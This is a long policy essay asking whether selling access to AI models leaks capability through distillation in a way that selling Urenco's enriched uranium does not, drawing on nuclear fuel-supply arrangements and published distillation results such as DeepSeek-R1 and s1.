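# Do AI model outputs leak capability in a way that enriched uranium does not?

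## What the comparison claims and how to test it

Most nuclear power stations run on enriched uranium, which has a raised share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment plants raise that share with gas centrifuges, which few countries can build, and a plant that makes reactor fuel could also make material for a bomb. A country without centrifuges can still run reactors by buying fuel, for instance from Urenco, a British, Dutch and German firm. Fuel banks hold reserves of low-enriched uranium for countries that fear a supplier might cut them off. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear security, describes these banks as a safety net for states that choose not to develop enrichment themselves.

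Several plans for the international control of artificial intelligence borrow from this arrangement. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) sketched a "Frontier AI Collaborative" that would acquire or develop advanced systems and spread access to them. It named the fuel bank of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear sites, as one possible model. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) went further and proposed a single institution that would have the sole right to develop advanced AI and would distribute the benefits. These plans are attractive because they would share the benefits of AI widely while keeping the dangerous systems where a few people can watch them.

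### The claim

The problem with the comparison is what the customer receives. A fuel assembly produces heat for a few years and then becomes waste. A utility can buy fuel for forty years without getting any closer to building a centrifuge, because nobody can learn from the pellets how to balance a rotor. That knowledge is held in drawings and by people, and is protected separately. The Carnegie Endowment (2013) noted that Urenco's governments, not its shareholders, bear the final responsibility for keeping the firm's know-how secure.

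AI companies mostly sell text, which is also what AI developers train their models on. Every answer a customer buys is therefore possible training material, on a subject the customer chose, from a better model than the customer could build. Reading an answer does not use it up, so a customer that saves enough of them can train a rival model on them. If that works well, selling the benefit also means selling some of the capability, and the nuclear arrangement has no counterpart in AI. Ho and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that broadly deployed models may be hard to protect from imitation.

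*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) compares a joint American and allied AI project to a central enrichment plant. The "fuel" is the trained model itself, which the project would ship to licensed organisations in the member countries. Inspectors would then watch for copying, much as the IAEA watches for diverted uranium. Belfield's other option keeps the model at the centre and lets users in member countries send it requests, which he expects to be more secure. It is surely more secure against theft of the model file, but a customer who sent enough requests might still be able to rebuild a good part of the model from its answers. The uranium comparison does not help assess that risk, because nuclear fuel has no equivalent of answering requests.

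Critics of the nuclear analogy have mostly focused on points other than leakage through outputs. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) published the objection that civil and military nuclear programmes are sharply distinct, while AI has no such division. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) comes closer to the leakage question, arguing that AI has no input that a cartel could withhold as it does enriched uranium, and that people can copy technical knowledge indefinitely. Belfield disputes the claim about inputs. By his count, each of the dual-use nuclear goods under export control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain have between one and three. If he is right, outputs might leak a great deal of capability and the recipient might still be held back by a lack of chips.

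None of this makes the comparison useless. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and concluded that the analogy can earn its keep even where the two fields differ, since finding out that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself worth knowing. Uranium can serve as the low end of a scale, a product that teaches its buyer next to nothing. (Next to nothing is not quite nothing. According to NTI, a state that draws on a fuel reserve must promise not to enrich the material further, and that promise would be pointless if the fuel were no head start for a state with centrifuges of its own.)

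### What an AI company's customer receives

A language model is a very large set of numbers called weights. Developers set the weights through training, in which a program runs enormous amounts of text through the model and adjusts the numbers until the model predicts the next piece of text well. Whoever holds the weights can run the model and alter it. Toner (2026), who heads a technology policy centre at Georgetown University and once sat on OpenAI's board, said in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that the file for a leading model is probably several terabytes. Toner pointed out that a thief with that file would not need the world-class team, the months of research or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into making it.

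Companies that want to retain control of a model store its weights on their own computers and sell access to it. Customers' software sends requests through an API (application programming interface), which returns the model's answer, or output. The output may be an essay, a working program or, from a model built for biology, the predicted shape of a protein.

A company may show or hide two kinds of model output, logits and reasoning traces. Language models produce text in tokens, pieces about as long as a short word. Before producing each token, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns these scores into probabilities. An ordinary user sees only the token that the system picked, while someone with the logits also sees the scores of all the others. A reasoning trace is the intermediate text that many recent models write before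 they answer, such as the working for a mathematics problem, including failed attempts.

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student picks up some of the teacher's abilities, and its developer needs only the teacher's outputs, not the teacher's weights.

Distillation is a legitimate technique in itself. Toner gives the example of Google, which distils its large Gemini models into the small, cheap Flash versions. She also notes that distillation cannot copy a model wholesale, a limit that the word "stealing" tends to obscure. It can speed up or replace some stages of building a model, chiefly making training data, but the developer has to do the rest.

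### Why access is the form of sharing in question

"Sharing the benefits of AI" can mean quite different things. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), distinguish three forms:

- sharing the resources for developing AI, which are computing power, technical talent, data, and information about training methods;
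- sharing access to finished systems, through applications, through APIs, or by publishing the weights;
- sharing the financial proceeds, such as part of the companies' profits or of the tax on them.

Money doesn't reveal how a model works. A government could spend it on chips, but it could do that with money from any source. Sharing resources is meant to give the recipient the ability to build models, so it would be odd to call that a leak. Access is meant to let the recipient use a system without gaining the means to make one, much as a buyer of reactor fuel gets the fuel without the means to enrich uranium. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, are an exception because publication deliberately hands over the whole model, so the comparison applies only to applications and APIs.

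GovAI's categories are less separate than they look. Under data, Dennis and colleagues list synthetic data, which is artificially generated material for training and testing models. They worry that it will widen the gap between rich and poor developers, because making good synthetic data requires access to a powerful model. By the same reasoning, a country with API access to such a model has a source of synthetic data, so a programme meant to share only access would also share a development resource.

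Some people would welcome leaks of capability. The GovAI report gives technological self-determination as one motive for benefit sharing, meaning that countries don't want to depend permanently on systems they have no say in. A memo published by Uppsala University (2026) urges mid-sized economies to pool computing power, energy, talent and data and develop competitive frontier models together. Capability leaked through another developer's API would help such a partnership. Whether leaks are bad depends on who receives the capability and what they intend to do with it, but we can ask how large the leaks are without settling whether they are bad.

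### Three ways for outputs to leak

The obvious way to get capability from a model's outputs is to train a student model on them. This takes a great many outputs, a model to train, and the chips to train it on.

A customer might also learn how the supplier's model is built. The model calculates each output from its weights, so someone who chooses queries cleverly may be able to work out facts about its internals, such as its dimensions. The number of outputs is a poor guide to the damage in this case, because a few answers could be enough to reveal a valuable secret. Toner observes that the secrets behind a training method often fit into a few sentences, perhaps one. She was talking about internal documents and employees who change jobs, though, and whether an API would reveal anything that valuable is a separate question.

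Outputs may also give a rival the engineering help it was missing. A model that writes training code, finds the bug in it and suggests the next experiment is doing the work of staff whom most countries cannot hire; Dennis and colleagues mention top researchers who earn over a million dollars a year. The customer can act on these answers without training a model on them. Toner told the senators that frontier companies increasingly rely on their own models to automate their work, and a paying customer can try the same with whatever models are on sale.

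These routes call for different defences. Hiding the reasoning trace makes the outputs less useful for training a student model, but it does little to limit what a customer gains when the model fixes a bug.

### Measuring a leak

Suppose a laboratory buys a million answers from a foreign model, trains on them, and ends up with a good model of its own. The answers may have contributed very little, since the laboratory might have built a good model without them.

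A capability leak, then, is what a recipient can do without the supplier, thanks to the outputs it received, beyond what it could have done by its best other route at the same cost. As a sum:

leak = (result with the outputs) − (result by the best other route at the same cost)

In an invented example, a laboratory with a fixed amount of computing power trains a model on the best material it can find without using a foreign model's worked solutions, and the model scores 40 out of 100 on a mathematics test. A model trained with the same computing power, but with those solutions in its training data, scores 65. The leak is the 25-point difference. The foreign model's own score, say 85, is not part of the calculation.

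If there were also an open-weight model that anyone could download, and a student trained on its solutions would score 60, the laboratory's best alternative to the foreign service would rise from 40 to 60. The leak from the foreign service would shrink to 5 points, even though the supplier sold the same answers and the student trained on them was as good as before. The size of a leak therefore depends on the recipient's alternatives as much as on the outputs, and it can fall to zero because free models improve, without the supplier changing anything.

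The condition "at the same cost" keeps the comparison from measuring the effect of a larger budget. If the answers cost a million dollars, the other route should also have a budget of a million dollars, to spend on more chips or on mathematicians who write out solutions by hand.

The condition "without the supplier" matters just as much. A tax office that runs on a foreign model and works twice as fast gets a large benefit. But if the supplier closes the account, the office is back where it started, like a utility whose fuel deliveries have stopped, and the leak is zero. The uranium case also shows why the comparison with other routes is necessary. Electricity from a reactor that runs on imported fuel could power centrifuges, but so could electricity from coal. If the two cost the same, the fuel has leaked nothing by that path.

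The measure has two problems. Points on a test are not equal units, and going from 40 to 65 may be far easier than going from 85 to 90. Worse, hardly anyone outside a laboratory observes the second term. Researchers can train two students and compare them, but a government can see, at best, what a foreign company took and what it later released, and has to guess what the company would have released otherwise. Toner judged that public information does not show how much distillation has helped the Chinese developers, though the extent of their efforts suggests that it helps somewhat.

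For an actual transfer, whether of fuel or of text, the definition comes down to four questions.

1. What did the recipient get? "Access to the model" is too vague an answer. Final answers alone, answers with reasoning traces, and logits are different goods, and so are a thousand of them and a billion.

2. What could the recipient then do without the supplier? This is where the best other route comes in, measured where somebody has measured it and estimated where nobody has.

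3. What else did the recipient need? Dennis and colleagues warn that a large amount of one resource may be worth little in isolation, because AI development needs all of them together. For the buyer of reactor fuel who wants to enrich uranium, the missing remainder is the entire centrifuge programme. For the buyer of model outputs it may be chips and a competent team, or it may be rather less.

4. What did the restriction cost honest users? A supplier can always bring the leak to zero by answering nobody. Short of that, Toner expects that many measures against distillation will also flag legitimate customers, and Ho and colleagues point out that a company which narrows its API to prevent imitation may rule out socially valuable uses that needed deeper access.

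## Urenco's enriched uranium: what a customer receives

Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, atoms of the same element with slightly different weights. About 0.7% is uranium-235, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Enrichment sorts the two isotopes to raise the share of uranium-235. The IAEA's *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2005), a study by outside experts of whether countries could share fuel plants, gives around 3.5% uranium-235 as the usual level for reactor fuel and about 93% as the customary level for weapons. Fuel today is often nearer 4.5%.

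### What a utility buys

Urenco enriches uranium, which is one of several steps between the mine and the reactor. World Nuclear News' *Urenco expansion plans to fuel nuclear growth* (2026) lists enrichment third, after mining and conversion (which turns the uranium into a gas) and before fuel fabrication. A utility can hire a different firm for each step. The IAEA experts mention a Finnish power station that, over two years, bought uranium from mines in seven countries, conversion in three countries and enrichment from three companies.

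The utility supplies natural uranium and pays Urenco to enrich it. The enriched uranium then goes to a fuel fabricator. The industry measures the work of enrichment in separative work units (SWU).

The number of SWU depends on three concentrations of uranium-235: in the feed that enters the plant, in the product, and in the tails, the depleted uranium left over. The standard formula assigns a value to each concentration x:

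V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

The work is the value of everything that comes out minus the value of what went in, with each value multiplied by the mass of its stream:

SWU = product × V(product) + tails × V(tails) − feed × V(feed)

Suppose a plant makes one kilogram of 4.5% fuel and leaves 0.3% uranium-235 in its tails. It needs 10.2 kilograms of natural uranium, of which 9.2 end up as tails. The values are 2.78 for the fuel, 5.77 for the tails and 4.87 for natural uranium. The work is therefore 2.78 + (9.2 × 5.77) − (10.2 × 4.87), or about 6.2 SWU.

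The Canadian Mining Journal's *Breaking the West’s enrichment bottleneck* puts the price at roughly $160 per SWU, so the enrichment in that kilogram is worth about $1,000. It also reports that 2.5 million SWU would fuel about 18 large reactors. That is about 140,000 SWU, or $22 million, per reactor each year.

The utility receives uranium enriched to an agreed concentration and no information about the machines. The IAEA experts classified shared fuel plants by how much of the technology the partners learn: all of it, enough to assemble and maintain the equipment, enough to operate it, or none. A utility that only buys enrichment belongs in the last group.

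### Who holds the centrifuge designs

Even Urenco does not own the designs of the centrifuges it runs. *Would Urenco's Sale Pose a Proliferation Risk?* (Hibbs and Rengifo, 2013) explains that the know-how belongs to the Enrichment Technology Company (ETC), which develops and makes the machines. Urenco built up that know-how over three decades and then transferred it to ETC. In 2013, Urenco and the French nuclear company Areva each owned half of ETC and had a licence to use its technology and sell enrichment worldwide.

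The split happened because France needed centrifuges. Areva's old plant used gaseous diffusion, which pumps uranium gas through porous membranes. This method consumes a great deal of electricity, and a new plant using it could not have competed. Britain, Germany and the Netherlands were willing to let Areva use Urenco's technology, but they wanted to keep control of the designs. The four governments settled the terms in the Treaty of Cardiff, signed in July 2005.

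The treaty text in the UK government's *Agreement regarding Collaboration in Centrifuge Technology* (2007) requires each government to ensure that ETC's shareholders do not gain access to classified information by reason of their shareholding. Urenco and Areva own ETC, which owns the centrifuge designs, but this gives them no right to see the designs. "Classified information" includes documents, drawings and any information built into the equipment, so the rule also covers what someone could learn by taking a machine apart.

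The treaty also requires anyone who wants to see the more sensitive material to have a security clearance and a reason to know it. Citizens of other countries need the consent of a committee of the four governments. The committee must agree unanimously before any of the technology leaves the four countries. If a government withdraws, the secrecy rules stay in force until the parties have arranged a replacement.

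Hibbs and Rengifo use the term "black box" for the plants that operate under the treaty, though the treaty itself does not. In principle, the enrichment firm runs the centrifuges and sells the product without access to the technology inside. In practice, Hibbs and Rengifo found a few "gray" areas, because nuclear regulators want evidence that a plant is safe and somebody has to assemble the centrifuges. In the United States, where Urenco has a plant in New Mexico, a small number of people at the regulator and at Urenco's own subsidiary had received some classified design information. Formal agreements cover who may have such access.

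This record is limited evidence, because France and the United States already had nuclear weapons and working enrichment industries, so neither had much reason to open the box. The arrangement has not yet been tested with an owner who badly wants what is inside.

EURODIF, another French enterprise, is a harder test because its customers were also part-owners, although it used diffusion rather than centrifuges. According to the IAEA experts, its five partners were France, Italy, Spain, Belgium and Iran, and each invested in proportion to its share of the enriched uranium. The only plant was in France, and France alone held the sensitive technology. Iran later recovered most of its initial investment, but the partnership gave it no access to the diffusion membranes. The centrifuge know-how that Iran eventually used came from A. Q. Khan's theft at Urenco in the 1970s, not from enriched uranium.

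### What a laboratory can learn from the uranium

A chemist with a sample of enriched uranium can still learn a little about its origin. About 55 in every million atoms of natural uranium are a third isotope, uranium-234. Uranium that has been in a reactor also contains uranium-236 and other isotopes. Operators tune enrichment plants for uranium-235, but enrichment also changes the levels of these minor isotopes.

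*Effects of Separation Processes on Minor Uranium Isotopes in Enrichment Cascades* (Wood, 2008) models how far enrichment shifts the proportions of the minor isotopes. Separation in a centrifuge depends on the difference between the weights of two molecules, while separation by diffusion depends on their ratio. A centrifuge plant and a diffusion plant can therefore deliver uranium with the same share of uranium-235 but slightly different amounts of the minor isotopes. A good laboratory might be able to tell which process made a sample, and whether the feed included uranium recovered from spent fuel. Wood had in mind investigators who might want to trace intercepted bomb material to the plant that made it.

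The evidence for this is weaker than the word "fingerprint", which Wood puts in quotation marks, suggests. His results are calculations, and he asked for experimental data to check them. He called the predicted differences significant and "perhaps measurable". When the feed is recovered uranium, he expected the two processes to be hard to distinguish at enrichment below 20% and easy to distinguish above it, so the fuel customer has the less informative kind of sample.

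Inspectors can learn more from a plant's waste, known as tails. Sharp (2013) showed in *Applications and Limitations of Nuclear Archaeology in Uranium Enrichment Plants* that the uranium-234 in the tails is related to the uranium-235 in the product, so inspectors can check whether a plant's declared history is plausible. They may be able to tell whether the plant made reactor fuel or something more highly enriched even without knowing the composition of the feed. Estimating how much it made is harder. A utility that receives only fuel cannot do this analysis.

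The isotopes in the enriched uranium do reveal what type of machine produced it, but everybody knows that Urenco uses centrifuges. They don't reveal the rotor design, or even anything comparable to a language model's internal dimensions, which researchers have worked out from its answers, so they don't add to the capability leak.

### The work already in the fuel

Fuel does give its buyer something of military value, the sorting Urenco has already done. Of every thousand atoms of natural uranium, about seven are uranium-235. A plant that lost none of those seven would remove about 844 of the other atoms to reach 4.5%, and only about 148 more to reach 90%. The number of atoms removed is not a measure of separative work (SWU), but it shows why most of the effort comes early.

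Fuel enriched to 4.5% already contains about 69% of the separative work (SWU) that goes into 90% uranium if both rounds of enrichment leave tails, the leftover uranium, at 0.3%. The share is about 76% if the second round stops at tails with the concentration of natural uranium, which could serve as feed again. The usual shorthand of "three quarters" is therefore fair. The IAEA experts estimate more loosely that starting from commercial enriched uranium leaves less than half of the work up to weapon level and cuts the amount of uranium needed as feed to less than a fifth.

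A country without centrifuges can use a fuel assembly only to run a reactor. Urenco has already done three quarters of the work of enriching the uranium to weapons grade, but the country has no means of doing the rest. It gains no enrichment capability, however much fuel it buys.

A country with its own centrifuges, however, could use them to enrich 4.5% fuel to 90% in roughly a quarter to a third of the time it would need starting from natural uranium. This is a leak of capability, and it is why supply from fuel reserves is conditional on a promise not to enrich the fuel further. The country could hardly buy the same head start elsewhere, since few suppliers will sell more centrifuges to a customer they distrust. But the gain is limited by the amount of fuel on hand. Once the diverted fuel runs out, the country returns to its earlier pace of enrichment and knows no more about centrifuges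 than it did before.

Fuel therefore transfers work and not know-how, and each SWU, unlike a saved model answer, serves only once.

### Why the arrangement holds

A reactor uses up its fuel, so the customer has to buy more. Between delivery and use, inspectors can count the heavy fuel assemblies and notice if any go missing. Nobody can make a second fuel assembly by copying the first.

US law requires civil nuclear agreements to set conditions on the material supplied, according to the Arms Control Association (2026). International inspection continues for as long as the material exists. The customer needs American consent before enriching it further or passing it on to a third country. If a customer without a recognised nuclear arsenal tests a bomb made with the material, or breaks its inspection agreement with the IAEA, the United States may demand the return of what it supplied. A right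 of return makes sense for uranium because a customer who gives it back no longer has it, whereas a customer who returned a file of model answers could keep a copy.

Inspections are poor at detecting secret work because the standard agreements focus on declared material, as the Arms Control Association says Iraq and North Korea showed in the early 1990s. Centrifuges, which a state can hide in a small building or underground, add to the problem. This weakness matters less for imported fuel than for enrichment plants. To use the fuel in a hidden plant, a government would have to remove it from a store where inspectors expect to find it, and so risk exposing the plant.

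This arrangement leaves an honest customer dependent on its suppliers. A utility that has given up on enrichment at home must trust that somebody will always sell it the service. The IAEA experts considered one remedy in which enrichment firms would promise to cover for one another. If a supplier cut off a country that had agreed not to build its own capacity, the other firms would step in. The experts saw an advantage in that no know-how would spread, and a disadvantage in that firms would have to keep idle capacity in reserve.

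Promises of this kind are persuasive only if there are enough sellers. *Internationalization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2017) observes that proposals for assured supply generally assume that existing suppliers are diverse enough. That assumption looks weaker than it used to. According to the Canadian Mining Journal, Russia has roughly 44% of the world's enrichment capacity, and a full American ban on its enriched uranium takes effect in 2028. Since Russia invaded Ukraine, some conversion and enrichment prices have risen to five to ten times their earlier level. A country could reasonably wonder whether buying fuel is as safe as its suppliers claim.

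### Selling fuel or selling plants

American policy has begun to move toward more enrichment plants. Mintz and Sharp (2026), in *Balancing global uranium enrichment needs and proliferation risks*, describe a contradiction: the Trump administration insists on zero enrichment in Iran and has been ready to use force to get it, yet seems willing to tolerate the same technology elsewhere. In late 2025 the White House said it supported the process leading to civil enrichment in South Korea, which earlier administrations had opposed. The president has also ordered officials to pursue at least 19 more civil nuclear agreements by the end of 2028, on top of the 26 in force. Mintz and Sharp worry that hurried negotiators will give way on enrichment to get agreements signed.

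Sharp and Mintz offer a framework for meeting the growing demand for nuclear energy without expanding access to enrichment technology. More countries would receive enriched uranium, but the number with access to the technology would stay the same.

Saudi Arabia is the awkward case because its agreement with the United States could allow enrichment. The Arms Control Association, which has read the text that the administration sent to Congress in August 2026, reports that both sides would have to consent in writing after a two-year joint study. Enrichment would initially be limited to 5%, and a further study could raise the limit to 20%. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Saudi Arabia, U.S. sign civil nuclear energy deal*, President Trump had written in July that "there will be no enrichment of material", but he gave no details. Press reports describe a black-box plant that the United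 States would build and run on Saudi soil.

The Arms Control Association opposes the deal, but its list of ways know-how might escape from such a plant is plausible. Information could slip out during the joint study, when the Saudi nuclear regulator asks how the plant works, or when the government prepares its declaration to the IAEA. Regulators were one of the gray areas in Urenco's plants too. More drastically, Saudi Arabia could fall out with the United States and seize the plant and its machines. The association says the United States has never supplied enrichment technology to a country without nuclear weapons, even in a black box, so there is no American experience of how well a black box would protect the technology.

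Supporters of the deal reply that Russia or China would otherwise supply the enrichment technology with weaker safeguards. They could, but neither has supplied it to Saudi Arabia so far, and the Arms Control Association points to a commercial reason they might not. Russia's state nuclear company prefers to sell reactors together with fuel for their whole lifetime. It would lose fuel sales if a customer could enrich its own uranium, so Russia profits from keeping the technology to itself.

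The case for selling fuel instead of plants also assumes that there will be enough fuel to sell. The Breakthrough Institute's *Abundant Fuel for Abundant Reactors* estimates that present American capacity would cover only 10 to 25% of the country's projected annual needs in 2050. According to the Canadian Mining Journal, however, Urenco's chief commercial officer said the company can add capacity faster than anyone builds nuclear power stations if customers make firm commitments. If he is right, capacity need not prevent the framework that Mintz and Sharp propose, but the framework would still need governments willing to remain dependent on a foreign supplier.

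## DeepSeek-R1's reasoning samples: what a student model learns from outputs

Unlike Urenco's fuel, a model's saved answers can be used to train another model. How good that model will be has to be tested. In results since 2015, some student models barely improve, while others come close to a teacher as much as twenty times their size.

### Learning from probabilities

Distillation began as a way to make good models cheaper to run. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) argues that when a model sorts images or sounds into categories, the probabilities it gives to wrong answers are informative. A good model shown a picture of a BMW gives "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but still a far larger one than it gives "carrot". A student model trained only on the label "BMW" doesn't receive this information about the other categories.

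These probabilities are often so small that training all but ignores them. A handwritten 2 might have one chance in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7. Hinton and colleagues enlarged such numbers by dividing every logit by a constant T, the temperature, before converting the logits to probabilities:

q_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i and q_i are the logit and probability for category i. T = 1 gives the ordinary formula, and a higher T brings the probabilities closer together. If 2, 3 and 7 were the only choices, a temperature of 20 would turn the probabilities above into about 0.54, 0.27 and 0.19.

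The student processes the same image at the same temperature. The training program then compares the two sets of probabilities by their cross-entropy:

loss = −Σ_i p_i × ln(q_i)

with p_i for the teacher's probabilities and q_i for the student's. If the teacher's are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the student's are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the loss is 1.00. It falls to 0.80 when the student matches the teacher exactly, and it can go no lower. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the loss.

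Where the researchers also knew the correct answers, they added a second term:

total loss = a × T² × (loss against the teacher, at temperature T) + (1 − a) × (loss against the correct answer, at temperature 1)

"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" reports that students generally did best when training gave the correct answers considerably less weight than the teacher's probabilities. The loss term for the teacher's probabilities is multiplied by T², where T is the temperature, because a high temperature shrinks that term's effect on the student's parameters.

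They tried the method on a standard set of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images and a smaller one made 146. When the smaller network also trained on the large one's probabilities, at a temperature of 20, it made 74. In another experiment, they removed every 3 from the smaller network's training images. It still recognised 877 of the 1,010 threes in the test, and 98.6% of them once the researchers had corrected its bias against that answer. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities the large network gave to "3" for images of other digits. A supplier that refused all questions on one subject might therefore still leak some ability in that subject.

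### Learning from text alone

An API customer often sees only the teacher's text. Training then treats each token the teacher wrote as correct, and the loss is −ln of the probability the student gave that token. A probability of 0.4 gives a loss of 0.92, while 0.7 gives 0.36. The program adds up these losses over the whole answer. Toner distinguishes this practice, in which one model effectively writes training data for another, from the 2015 method.

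A single reply contains much less information in this form. Suppose the teacher's probabilities for the next token are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. One reply that includes the probabilities gives all three exactly, while a reply without them gives one token. A customer could send the same request 100 times and count, but the typical error of such an estimate is

√(p × (1 − p) / n)

which for p = 0.7 and n = 100 is about 0.05. The customer would typically count somewhere between 65 and 75 of the likeliest token. Getting the error down to 0.005 would take about 8,400 requests, and a token with a probability of one in a million would almost certainly never appear.

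The student doesn't need such precise estimates, though. If the text is sampled at temperature 1, the student's loss, averaged over many samples, equals its cross-entropy against the teacher's probabilities. Training on text therefore pushes the student towards the same target as training on probabilities, with extra noise that averages out over many prompts. An answer of several thousand tokens also gives the student several thousand training targets. Withholding the probabilities makes distillation slower and more expensive, but doesn't prevent it.

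### ChatGPT's imitators in 2023

The first big wave of student models trained on a commercial chatbot's text seemed very successful. Vicuna's developers claimed it had 90% of ChatGPT's quality, and people in the industry began to say that closed models would soon have no advantage. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) checked the claim by training their own imitators. They trained open models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens, mostly ChatGPT conversations and answers that people had posted online.

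Human raters judged about 70% of the best imitator's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of knowledge, programming and problem-solving, broad imitation improved none of the scores and lowered some. The imitators had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, the original model did the same 13% of the time and the imitator 81% of the time, almost as often as ChatGPT did when asked again. Many of those lists were wrong, and raters without expert knowledge missed the errors.

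Imitating ChatGPT on a single task worked better. The researchers had ChatGPT write 6,000 short factual questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, a test of general knowledge. The 13-billion-weight model scored 20 on that test before any imitation, 15 after training on the broad collection, and 27 after training on the 6,000 targeted examples, compared with ChatGPT's 31.

Gudibande and colleagues blamed the base model, which is the model after its initial training on huge amounts of text and before any imitation. They thought this initial training supplies most of what a model knows, and a little further training only teaches it to draw on that knowledge. Scores rose steadily with larger base models but not with more imitation data. They added that a developer could easily copy the behaviour of a supplier's model if its own base model was as good as the supplier's. Hardly any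 outsider had such a base model in 2023. They also said they had tried only simple ways of collecting data.

### One base model, trained two ways

Less than two years later DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, published a much more encouraging result for students in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). R1 writes a long reasoning trace before each answer. DeepSeek developed this ability mainly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training favours the attempts that succeed. (Whether DeepSeek also trained on American models' outputs is a separate dispute.) R1 wrote 16 attempts at each question, and each attempt got a score:

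A_i = (r_i − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

where r_i is the reward for attempt i. Training makes attempts with a positive score likelier and attempts with a negative score less likely. If 4 of the 16 are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, each right attempt scores 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, no attempt is better than any other and the model learns nothing from the question.

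A weak model can get stuck at this point. DeepSeek's early runs with small models brought no meaningful improvement on AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, and the models repeated themselves as their answers grew longer. But reinforcement learning alone raised the score of the large base model behind R1 from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME. Through distillation, a small model that can't find a successful attempt for itself can still copy one from a teacher.

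DeepSeek put together 804,745 samples with an average length of 5,355 tokens, or about 4.3 billion tokens in all. Nearly half were mathematics and about a quarter were programming. About 600,000 were reasoning samples from an intermediate version of R1, left after DeepSeek discarded the attempts with wrong answers. The rest, on subjects such as writing and factual questions, came largely from the training data of an earlier DeepSeek model. DeepSeek then trained six smaller models on the collection, four from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from Meta's Llama family. It didn't use reinforcement learning on these students, although it expected that doing so would improve them substantially.

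On the 2024 AIME, the Qwen students scored 28.9% with 1.5 billion weights, 55.5% with 7 billion, 69.7% with 14 billion and 72.6% with 32 billion. R1, which has 671 billion weights, scored 79.8%. GPT-4o, a leading commercial model that did not write a reasoning trace before answering, scored 9.3%.

Measuring how much capability leaks through R1's samples also requires the score of a model trained without them. DeepSeek's researchers trained the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen base by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and science, without R1's samples, and tested the result.

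| Test | Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning | Qwen 32B, distilled from R1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 47.0 | 72.6 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics problems) | 91.6 | 94.3 | 97.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0 | 62.1 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2 | 57.2 | 65.9 |

Training on R1's outputs gave a 25.6-point advantage on AIME, or almost four more questions on a paper of fifteen. DeepSeek has published R1's weights, so nobody needed to extract anything from it. But the student models learned only from text, so an outsider with the same text could have trained the same models.

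The 25.6-point gap doesn't measure the leak "at the same cost", because the two runs did not have equal budgets. The reinforcement learning ran for more than 10,000 steps of 512 attempts each, so the model wrote over five million attempts, many times the number of samples in the distillation set. Distillation was almost certainly cheaper for the student's developer, which suggests that a comparison at equal cost would show a larger gap. On the other hand, a single reinforcement learning run by one team may not be the best alternative to distillation. Alibaba's own reasoning model of the same size did only slightly better, at 50.0, but later methods may do better still. The tests also cover only reasoning, so they don't show whether the students gained any general knowledge, which is where the imitators of 2023 had failed.

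The base models may also have been trained on other companies' outputs. DeepSeek found many answers by OpenAI's models among the web pages used to train its own base model, and says it did not include them on purpose. Anyone who trains on recent web pages probably has the same problem, so part of what a student would have achieved without deliberate training on a supplier's outputs may already come from suppliers' outputs in its base model's data.

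### How much the student already knew

If a base model already has much of the ability, a student might need very few samples. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces. They chose the questions for difficulty, diversity and quality, and their tests supported all three criteria. The student scored 50% on the 2024 AIME, and 57% when the researchers made it reason for longer by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop.

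DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size reached 72.6%, but with about 800 times as many samples as Muennighoff and colleagues used. The comparison is rough, because they started from a version of Qwen that Alibaba had already trained to follow instructions. Even so, a thousand good examples brought their student to about the level DeepSeek reached with its long reinforcement learning run. A supplier that looks only for very high request volumes would miss a customer who wanted a thousand answers.

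*Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which discusses the same experiment, concludes that reasoning ability is latent in the base model's weights. DeepSeek drew a similar conclusion from its reinforcement learning. If they are right, the teacher's traces mostly show the student how to use ability it already has. Some capability still leaks, because a developer who lacks another cheap way to bring that ability out gains from the traces. But a thousand worked solutions by good mathematicians, or a better method of reinforcement learning, might make the traces unnecessary.

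Distillation's advantage also shrinks as the student's training budget grows. In *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), Busbridge and colleagues derived formulas that predict a student's cross-entropy from the resources that go into it. They found that distillation cannot beat ordinary training on text when both have enough data or computing power. Distillation is worthwhile when the student's computing or token budget is below a threshold that depends on the student's size, and the teacher already exists or will have other uses.

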